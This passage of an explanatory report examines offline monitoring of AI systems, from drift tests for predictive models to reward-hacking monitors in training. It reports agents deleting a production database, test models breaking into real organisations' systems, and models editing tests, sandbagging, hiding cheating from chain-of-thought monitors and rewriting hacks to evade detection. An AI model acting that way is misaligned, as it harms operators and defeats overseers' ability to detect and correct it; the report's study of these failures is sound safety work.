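| A car fails to brake for a pedestrian | 20 minutes | up to 24 hours | 1 hour | none possible | too late | 1.3 seconds |
| An agent deletes a database, with no undo | 1 minute | up to 24 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 27 hours | immediate |
| An agent deletes a database, with a 48-hour undo | 1 minute | up to 24 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 27 hours | 48 hours |
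| A hospital score misjudges one patient | 30 days | up to 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 90 days | 6 hours |
| A model learns a flaw 50 days before release | 1 hour | up to 24 hours | 2 days | 7 days | 10 days | 50 days |

A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes hard. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within about 1.3 seconds. The fault tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the possible failure. According to *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), the reaction to a fault has to succeed before that interval ends. An offline monitor can't meet this requirement, however fast its reviewers are, because the log arrives 20 minutes later and the monitor has no link to the brakes.

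**Deleting files.** In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that supplies software to rental businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent needed a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, and that the whole sequence took nine seconds. According to Railway's account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the programming interface that the agent used deleted data immediately, with no undo, whereas customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through Railway's dashboard. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the programming interface.

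With that change, the nightly monitor in the table would go from far too late to 21 hours to spare, without any modification to the monitor itself. The margin disappears if the reviewers work only on weekdays. They would not see a deletion made at 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, and the undo window would have closed on Sunday evening.

Sakharov describes a similar solution at the collider. Some beam failures become dangerous within one or a few turns of the ring, and each turn takes about 90 microseconds. Where no system could detect the failure and respond in time, engineers rely on absorbers and collimators that protect the equipment by blocking the beam. An undo window also works without detecting anything. For many agent errors, extending the deadline this way is probably easier than speeding up the review.

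**A declining hospital score.** If a score wrongly rates a patient as safe tonight, treatment may help only within the next six hours, so a verdict in 90 days is useless to that patient. It can still help later patients if the score is gradually losing accuracy. Suppose the score misses one extra patient in the first month, two in the second, and so on, for a total of 300 over two years. If the hospital's limit is six extra misses a month, and staff correct the score 90 days after it reaches that limit, the total is 45, and the monitor has prevented the other 255. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the monitor detects six extra misses as soon as it has the data. As the CUSUM example showed, detecting a small change can take thousands of labelled predictions.

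Before release, developers can often undo a flaw that arose in a training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when the company saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without doing the assigned task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model from before it had learned the behaviour, and changed the training tasks.

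This works only for flaws that show up before release. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview, the model from that training run, more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A model can also do harm before release if it has access to real systems during tests.

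### What reversibility leaves out

PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had more than 30 hours of disruption, and the resulting loss of business was permanent. The deadline for a useful verdict was also unclear at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that early communication with Railway suggested the data were unrecoverable. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told another customer that a deletion through the same interface was immediate and permanent. Operators can't plan on a recovery that the provider doesn't expect to succeed.

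Other actions cannot be undone. If an agent sends a stranger a password, the owner can change it, but nobody can make a patient's leaked medical history secret again. A late verdict may still limit the consequences, for example by prompting the hospital to warn the patient. Sakharov would call this mitigation rather than prevention, and it also has to happen in time to help.

### When harm needs more than one error

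Kaakai and Raffi's assumption that no single wrong prediction causes a disaster gives an offline monitor more time to detect a fault before it causes harm. For example, a classifier may start to fail persistently in a system where harm occurs only if a backup fails too. If the backup fails about once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 30-day fault is about 7%. If a daily review leads someone to fix the classifier within 24 hours, the chance falls to about 0.24%. In this case, an offline monitor reduces the risk of an accident even though it never blocks an output.

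The calculation requires a backup that fails independently of the classifier. Agents often work without one. At PocketOS, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the entire account, so a single bad decision was enough to cause harm.

### Protecting the next person

An offline finding can protect people other than the first victim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through the records of 141,006 test runs. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, long after the break-ins had ended. In one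 of them, a model had published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, so even a daily review would have been too late for those systems.

The review still offered protection. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, so no later run could cause the same harm during the investigation. It then told the two affected organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

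An earlier review might have prevented more harm. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left internet access open. If someone had read the January transcript by March, Anthropic might have closed the connection before the other three incidents. But Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

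Each run in these incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A monitor that read partial transcripts every hour might have alerted someone in time to end a run before the worst harm occurred.

### Errors that cascade

An agent's mistake can become harder to undo as the agent keeps working. Reversing a wrong edit at step 10 may take seconds, but by step 200 the agent may have built other changes on it or released the code to customers. Monitors that run alongside coding agents provide some evidence of how much harm a delay does.

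In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor at Meta that never makes the agent wait. Every few steps, a language model reads the transcript in the background and, if it finds a problem, adds advice to the agent's input. The agent recovered in 91% of 5,194 cases where the conversation contained a single piece of advice, and in 79% of 5,360 cases where it contained several. Another language model judged the agent to have recovered if it made progress and did not repeat the misbehaviour over the next 15 steps. Many of the problems were mild, such as repeatedly reading an unchanged file, so a short delay did little damage. The figures don't show that late advice can undo a destructive command.

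Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cadence* that when a runtime monitor is even a few steps behind, a severe error may cascade into an unrecoverable failure before the inspection finishes. This warning applies more strongly to a monitor that receives the transcript after the run.

Wang and colleagues also tested how often a monitor should intervene, using 155 programming tasks on which an unmonitored agent had failed. The agent solved 37 of the tasks when the monitor gave advice every 3 steps, and 22 when it gave advice every 15 steps. The agent also gets less advice in total when the interval is longer, so lateness may not explain the whole difference. Their own monitor varies its intervals, and 23 of the 284 failures they analysed with it were tasks that ended before the first inspection.

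### What a developer can claim

An offline monitor is not primarily a real-time safeguard, because it can't be relied on to stop the action it judges. Its late verdicts can still prevent harm by leading people to restore data, correct a declining score or discard a flawed stretch of training. This protection depends on people responding, and on the harm being slow, reversible or preventable in a later case.

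A safety argument, which sets out why a system is acceptably safe, should therefore treat each kind of failure separately. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) does this for measures that operate while a system is in use, arguing their effectiveness for each class of potentially hazardous error. For an offline monitor, the developer would need to state how soon the harm becomes irreversible, show that the worst-case delay is shorter, and give evidence that the monitor detects the failure and that the response works. Planting a failure and timing the whole process, including the repair, would test most of this at once.

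When a failure is irreversible as soon as it happens, the developer can claim only that the monitor helps reduce repeat failures. Suppose an agent makes such an error ten times a year, always for the same fixable reason. The monitor flags 70% of the errors, and the developer needs a week to fix the cause after the first flag. On average, about 1.4 errors occur by the time the monitor flags one, counting the flagged error, and another 0.2 occur during the repair. The yearly total falls from ten to about 1.6, but the first error is as likely as before.

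Anthropic's August account shows what happens when no other safeguard catches fast failures. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the incidents, it added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks the command before it runs.

With the nightly monitor and the 48-hour undo, a developer could claim that staff will reverse most accidental database deletions in time, if tests show that the monitor's recall is high enough and someone is on duty at weekends. The claim would not cover an agent that emails the customer list to a stranger. To prevent that, the developer needs a live block on outgoing email or an agent that has no access to the list.

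## Monitoring training runs and tests during development

Before release, developers usually still have time to repair the component when a monitor's verdict arrives late. But if they train the component to avoid bad verdicts, it may learn to hide its failures.

Much of the monitoring at this stage looks for reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program or another language model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For example, an agent assigned to repair code might earn a reward when the code passes its tests. If the agent can edit the tests, it can earn the reward without repairing anything, and training will then reinforce the editing.

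### What the monitor reads

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tasks and their reward code | A loophole, before any training on it | Loopholes that only a capable model would find |
| Training episodes | Hacks the model has started to use | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Evaluation transcripts | Behaviour in situations the developers chose | Different behaviour outside tests |
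| Chains of thought | Intentions that the actions don't show | Intentions the model doesn't write down |
| Settings of the training process | Mistakes such as a grader that can see the reasoning | Effects that nobody thought to look for |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company monitored the development of Claude Mythos Preview. Before training, Anthropic checked the tasks for loopholes and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It found and fixed many faults, but it knows that some got through and has not measured what share the check catches. During training, it monitored episodes, which are single attempts at a task. It used the same tools to filter the example outputs that the model learned to imitate in another part of training.

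In the episodes, Anthropic saw reward hacking that loosely resembled the model's later misbehaviour in internal use, but could not tell at the time how it would carry over to real work.

Evaluation transcripts come from tests that the model doesn't learn from. They are easier to compare across versions, but models increasingly recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal computations showed that it suspected a test without mentioning this in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers note that such awareness has already affected alignment test results. A monitor that reads only the transcript can't determine whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

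Training settings can have unexpected effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to hack their tasks. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting version. The model's reasoning matched its output in the run without the penalty, but not in the run with it. Two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference, but the result is a reason to store the settings alongside the episodes.

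### From a flagged episode to a fix

A training run can produce far more text than people can read, so monitoring usually starts by sampling episodes and scoring them automatically. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, splits each long transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk to show the monitor what the task was. A language model then gives a score from 0 to 10, with a reason. People read the transcripts that score above a threshold.

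The threshold depends on how much the reviewers can read. METR estimates that its staff can handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, its best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking in a test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled episodes contain a hack. The monitor would flag 87 of those 100, along with 495 harmless episodes, so about one in seven flagged episodes would contain a hack.

The reviewers then have to find the cause. A reward hack may come from an error in the reward code or from access to a file that the agent should not have been able to open, and fixing the problem removes the opportunity for the hack. Other causes are harder to find. When Anthropic's models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, the company traced the refusals to stylistic features of the prompts and to an imbalance between two kinds of training data. It corrected the imbalance without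 training on any safety research requests, so fewer refusals of such requests would indicate that it had found the real cause.

Developers can test the scoring step with planted transcripts. Anthropic gave a key component of its training monitor a set of realistic reward hacks. For about 90% of them, the component detected the hack often enough that staff would have rated it a severe issue. The hacks it missed were mostly subtle. In some, the model did only the part of the task that the grader would check. In another, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

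Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them less detectable. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of rewriting and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

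### Reading another model's reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study of this kind of monitoring by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The agent was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, and its coding tasks required it to add a feature so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the episodes for signs that the agent was hacking or skipping the tests.

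During training, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every task. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. Both leave distinctive text in the code, so once the researchers knew about the hacks, they could find them with a simple text search. Baker and colleagues used the search results as ground truth to compare two versions of the monitor.

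| What GPT-4o read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The reasoning helped because the agent often wrote openly that it was going to cheat. The precision figures are rough and probably too low, because the monitor looked for every kind of misbehaviour. If it correctly flagged a hack that the text search didn't cover, that counted as a false alarm.

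The monitor ran while the agent trained, but it counts as offline here because its verdict neither stopped an episode nor changed the reward. Researchers read the flagged episodes and fixed the tasks, and the rate of each hack then fell sharply.

For these two hacks, the monitor saved little time. The researchers noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor did, and they think they would soon have found the other hack too. The monitor was probably more useful for hacks that worked only in particular tasks. In one, the agent decompiled a leftover file that contained the reference solution. In another, it read the expected answers out of the test files. The 95% recall doesn't cover these task-specific hacks. Baker and colleagues found few hacks that the monitor missed, but they did not search for them systematically.

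### Monitors on labelled transcripts

Researchers need transcripts with known labels to measure recall on more varied behaviour. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 with some behaviour of concern. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but estimates that about 6% of them, or about 490, are mislabelled, so it reports monitor performance only on the reviewed transcripts.

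Only about 170 of the 1,676 transcripts show behaviour that arose naturally, including 103 with reward hacking. METR found these through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then reviewed them manually. It produced the other 1,505 by instructing models to misbehave. Most of these concern sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's ability. The instructed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often mentioned its instructions, which would have made detection too easy. METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

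| Behaviour | AUROC of the best monitor | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Sandbagging | 0.91 | 0.78 |

AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A monitor that assigned scores at random would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor made detection of sandbagging clearly worse but made little difference for reward hacking. A sandbagging agent may leave no trace in its actions, since a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one. The reward hacking result seems to conflict with OpenAI's jump from 60% to 95%, but METR's comparison is weak because it had only a few reward hacks with visible reasoning. METR's best monitor, GPT-5, is also much stronger than GPT-4o and may have recognised hacks from the code alone.

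The monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, altered the clock so that measured times came out a thousand times shorter. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0, with an explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

METR doesn't consider a high score on MALT necessary or sufficient for detecting real risks. MALT's instructed examples are often obvious, and it contains no severe sandbagging that arose naturally. Competent sandbagging might look just like a weaker model's work, and a monitor would then have to compare results across many tasks to notice it.

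METR also edited the agent's reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mix of languages, and the monitors did about as well as before. These edits made the agent's intention harder to read but left it in the reasoning, whereas training against a monitor can remove it.

### Adding the monitor's score to the reward

If a monitor can detect cheating in a model's reasoning, an obvious next step is to penalise the model whenever the monitor detects it. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. They told the agent not to modify the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. They counted an episode as cheating if the final code passed all the tests but failed once they undid the agent's changes to them. This gave them ground truth that didn't depend on the monitor, which read only the chain of thought in this experiment.

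An agent trained only to pass the tests cheated more and more, but openly. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost all of its cheating. A second agent earned the reward only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. This agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. It still cheated at a significant rate, however, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. The agent's reasoning described sensible ways to fix the problem, but the agent then edited a test to make the test always pass.

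Without the independent check, the researchers would have seen a model that performed better and almost never triggered the monitor, with no sign that it was still cheating.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains such results through the agent's incentives. A simple version of the calculation gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and subtracts a penalty whenever the monitor flags a violation:

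expected reward = chance of success − penalty × chance of detection

Suppose honest work succeeds half the time, cheating succeeds 90% of the time, and the penalty for detected cheating is 1. The monitor catches 95% of the cheating that the agent discusses openly and 10% of the cheating it doesn't mention. If there are no false alarms, honest work earns 0.50 on average, open cheating −0.05 and silent cheating 0.80. The penalty removes the incentive to cheat openly, but silent cheating still earns the most.

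A larger penalty doesn't reliably solve this. In the example, any penalty above 4 makes honest work the best choice. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest work, the penalty has to exceed 8, and at that level an honest agent earns less than 0.1 on average. If the monitor flags silent cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough. Improving the monitor helps, but Baum argues that further training can then make the agent better at evading it.

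The incentive doesn't take effect immediately, because training can reinforce silent cheating only after the agent has tried it. Early in training, OpenAI's second agent produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated no more often. The harm came later, and the researchers needed ground truth to tell when. They suggest leaving the chain of thought unrestricted and accepting some loss of performance or higher costs.

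A model can also hide its intentions more easily if it has better control over what it writes, so OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats poor control as reassuring. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

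### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers can put pressure on the chain of thought without intending to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, estimates the effect of training on the chain of thought from a small run that was not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, while the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

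Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, so the model did not cheat less. If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46 while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80, so a monitor that looked only for admissions would have reported an improvement.

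In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change, although a single small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a production model.

For production models, most of the evidence comes from developers who searched their past training runs. OpenAI built a system that automatically detects whether a grader had access to the chain of thought (CoT), and found that this had happened accidentally during the reinforcement learning (RL) of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw OpenAI's account before publication, assesses OpenAI's evidence that the error did little damage in *A review of "Investigating the consequences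 of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

OpenAI had two main lines of evidence. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that did not, and OpenAI's general measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training and again found no effect on that measure.

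Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, and estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error had raised. Its main reservation is that small effects could go unnoticed. Graders with slightly different prompts already disagree with one another in perhaps 3% of cases, which could hide a further 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning. Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If the grader affected 1.5% of the run and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the pressure would have applied to 1.5 billion tokens, which is more training than most studies of the problem have used.

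Redwood considers a case in which the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader lowered the reward each time. That would be only 15 in every million training episodes, far too few to change an average. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning stayed readable in every other way, so OpenAI's general measure would not change either. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed this kind of admission. OpenAI also ran experiments with known amounts of pressure and saw no substantial change, but those experiments covered other features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded.

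Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. A technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was confined to office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning. According to a summary on the financial site Webull, the company's August 2026 risk report gives a figure of at least 2.7% for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a target of less than 0.1%.

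A simple check of the training process could have caught the larger error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders receive. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 samples contain no example is about 0.02%. The same audit would probably have missed an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. At a rate of 0.01%, a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an example. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

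Even if graders never saw a model's reasoning, other pressures would still affect it. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, so a habit of leaving things out may pass from one model to the next. Rewarding good-looking final answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

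### Choosing between models by monitor score

A monitor that measures failures reliably can become unreliable when developers use its score to train the model. If the score affects the reward, training favours failures that the monitor misses, which it otherwise has no particular tendency to do. Using scores to choose between finished models is an intermediate case, because it affects which model people use but doesn't change the models themselves.

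Suppose a developer has trained three candidates and releases the one with the fewest flagged hacks. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Hacks per 1,000 episodes | Share the monitor catches | Flagged hacks per 1,000 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| B | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| C | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The developer picks C, which hacks the most and hides it best. If the monitor caught the same share of hacks in every candidate, the developer would correctly pick B. Selection therefore creates the same kind of pressure as training if the candidates differ in how well they hide their failures.

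A single choice between candidates creates much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning does. Picking one of eight candidates transfers at most three bits of information from the monitor, while reinforcement learning can apply the monitor's score to millions of episodes. A single choice can only favour concealment that a candidate already has, but training can produce concealment and then improve it.

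OpenAI's experiments partly support this, although they involved choosing between solutions from one model rather than between models. Baker and colleagues had an agent write up to 32 solutions, stopping when one passed the monitor. For the agent trained without the monitor, the share of accepted solutions that involved cheating stayed low, but midway through training the agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. Filtering made almost no difference for the agent trained against the monitor, because nearly everything it wrote already passed.

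A team may compare dozens of versions of a model, adjust the training after each comparison and start the next model from the best version. These choices add up, and Anthropic warns that frequent adjustment against an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even repairing tasks after a monitor flags them creates a slight pressure of this kind, because hacks that the monitor misses stay in training and continue to earn rewards. They had not seen evidence of harm from this in practice.

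A developer can't avoid the pressure entirely, since a monitor whose results never influence a decision is useless. Anthropic tries to limit it by keeping three sets of data separate. When a monitor or an audit finds a problem, staff build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. They train the fix on a third set. They don't use the original monitor in this process, so its later results are still informative.

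The design of the fix also matters. After pilot use of Mythos Preview revealed destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra access, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise such behaviour and give no reward for finishing the work. Withholding that reward removes the advantage silent cheating had in the earlier calculation, where it raised the chance of success from 50% to 90%.

Developers can also check for concealment directly by setting aside some tasks where a program can detect cheating without the monitor, as OpenAI did by undoing the agent's changes to the tests. If the monitor's recall on those tasks falls from one version of the model to the next, the model is probably getting better at hiding its cheating, even if the number of flags looks encouraging. The check covers only the kinds of cheating the program can recognise, and it works only while the developers keep those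 tasks out of training.

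## Monitoring deployed predictive models

A deployed radiology tool or credit-scoring model usually stays fixed between updates, so it can't learn to evade its monitor as a model in training can. But patients, borrowers and equipment change, and the model's accuracy may fall long before anyone has the outcome data to detect it.

### Changes in inputs and changes in answers

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each correct answer given the inputs.

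Suppose a lender's model has a single input, whether an applicant has high debts, and forecasts the chance of default. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Applicants with high debts | Default rate, low debts | Default rate, high debts | Actual defaults overall | Model's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| New advertising | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
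| Recession | 20% | 4% | 20% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The advertising attracts more applicants with high debts, so a test on the inputs raises an alarm even though the forecasts are still correct. In the recession, applicants' data look the same as before, so the test detects no change, even though defaults are now twice as common as the model forecasts.

Faults in the data can look like either kind of drift. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match subscribers with their listening history and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but the subscribers are no more likely to leave. A drift test on the activity data can't distinguish these two changes, even though the first may call for retraining and the second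 for a repair to the software.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications, excluding those on large language models. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic appears in 19 of them as a measure of data drift, more than any other named statistic.

The two-sample version of the test compares an old and a new sample of one numerical input. For any value *x*, the cumulative distribution F(*x*) is the share of a sample at or below *x*. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

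D = max |F_old(*x*) − F_new(*x*)|, over all values of *x*

For example, if 50% of last year's applicants were 40 or younger and 44% of this month's are, the gap at 40 is 0.06. D is then at least 0.06, and larger if the gap is wider at some other age.

For two samples of *n* records each, the threshold at the 5% level is approximately

1.358 × √(2/*n*)

If nothing has changed, D exceeds this threshold about 5% of the time. The threshold is about 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 and 0.006 for two samples of 100,000.

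The test therefore flags differences that don't matter when the logs are large. Suppose applicants' ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the average applicant is now four months older, which makes D about 0.011. The test will probably miss this shift with 1,000 records in each sample and almost certainly flag it with 100,000. The shift is real but unlikely to make a credit score less accurate. A stricter significance level hardly helps, because the threshold for 100,000 records is only about 0.009 even at the 0.1% level.

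Operators also tend to run many tests. A monitor that checks 50 inputs every day at the 5% level raises an average of 2.5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed.

*Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (2022) compared drift measures with actual performance on eight public datasets. Two common measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the population stability index, easily found shifts in the data but failed to detect when performance got worse and gave too many false positives. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers rely on such measures even though they correlate only weakly with performance. A fault that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other column may make its performance considerably worse.

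### Measuring the loss of performance

A monitor should measure how much worse the predictions have become, and the operator has to decide how large a loss is acceptable. Suppose a model was 92% accurate at release and the operator will accept a fall to 90%. With 1,000 predictions whose correct answers are available, the margin of error on the current accuracy is about 1.7 percentage points. With 10,000, it is about 0.5 points. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise without causing alarms over losses the operator would accept.

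*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) develops tests for deviations above a chosen size. Repeated checks need a statistical correction because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Repeated t-tests without this correction far exceeded their 5% limit on false alarms when tested on models whose accuracy had not changed. CUSUM schemes, which use a running score to detect slow changes, worked best when any fall in accuracy mattered, but other schemes were more reliable when the operator tolerated a small fall.

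The performance measure also has to capture the errors that cause harm. If 5% of head scans show a brain bleed, a tool that never reports one is 95% accurate. A hospital therefore needs to track recall, the share of actual bleeds that the tool reports, preferably separately for each scanner and patient group. Drift tests are still useful for finding broken data and for investigating why performance has fallen.

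### Late and missing outcomes

If a hospital model predicts whether patients will return within 30 days of discharge, a monitor that needs the full outcome is at least 30 days late. In the earlier CUSUM example, detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% took about 1,450 labelled predictions, which adds another 29 days at 50 discharges a day. The alarm therefore comes about 59 days after the change, when the model has scored nearly 3,000 more patients.

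Some errors appear sooner, since a patient whom the model rated as safe may return on day 3, but confirming that a patient did not return takes the full 30 days. If the monitor used only the outcomes known by day 3, every "safe" rating it could check would be wrong. A fairer early check compares patients at the same stage, for example this month's returns within seven days with last year's. This can give a warning after a week, as long as early returns remain a good guide to later ones.

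Other outcomes take longer. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer reports it, and that a loan default may follow months after the lending decision.

Some outcomes are never observed. A lender, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records can't show how many good borrowers the model turned away. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's error before deployment when past decisions determined which outcomes exist and the new population also differs from the old one. On intensive-care records, its estimates tracked the true error more closely than methods that dealt with only one of these problems. The method assumes that the recorded inputs explain which cases have outcomes, so it would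 not work if loan officers rejected people because of something they noticed in an interview and didn't write down.

Access to care can also affect which outcomes a hospital records. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in high-income areas, who may find it easier to attend the appointments where doctors record a diagnosis. A monitor that simply averages over the recorded diagnoses would give these patients too much weight.

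The model's own predictions can change the outcomes too. Suppose it correctly flags a patient as high risk and staff treat the patient successfully. The prediction then looks like a false alarm in the record. Naveed and colleagues found this difficulty in one of the studies they reviewed. A hospital that retrained its model on such records might teach it that these patients had been at low risk.

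### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because outcomes come late, researchers have developed methods that estimate current accuracy from unlabelled data. Each relies on an assumption about what has changed.

**Importance weighting** estimates a model's current accuracy from old labelled cases by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of scans from fixed scanners and 80% of scans from portable ones. If 20% of last year's scans came from portable scanners, its overall accuracy was 92%. If the share is now 50%, its estimated accuracy falls to 87.5%. The method assumes that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, so that the tool is still right on 80% of portable scans.

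**Confidence-based estimation** estimates a model's accuracy by averaging its confidence scores. If the average over 1,000 predictions is 0.90, about 900 should be correct. The scores must be calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many models are overconfident, so engineers first use labelled data to adjust the scores. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) also assumes that no concept drift has occurred, and warns that the method may otherwise understate a change in performance. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) limits its guarantee to periods when the scores are calibrated for current data, because drift can undo the calibration.

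**Optimal transport** pairs each new case with an old labelled one and gives the new case the old one's label. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the real outcomes have not, for example when software loses part of the data.

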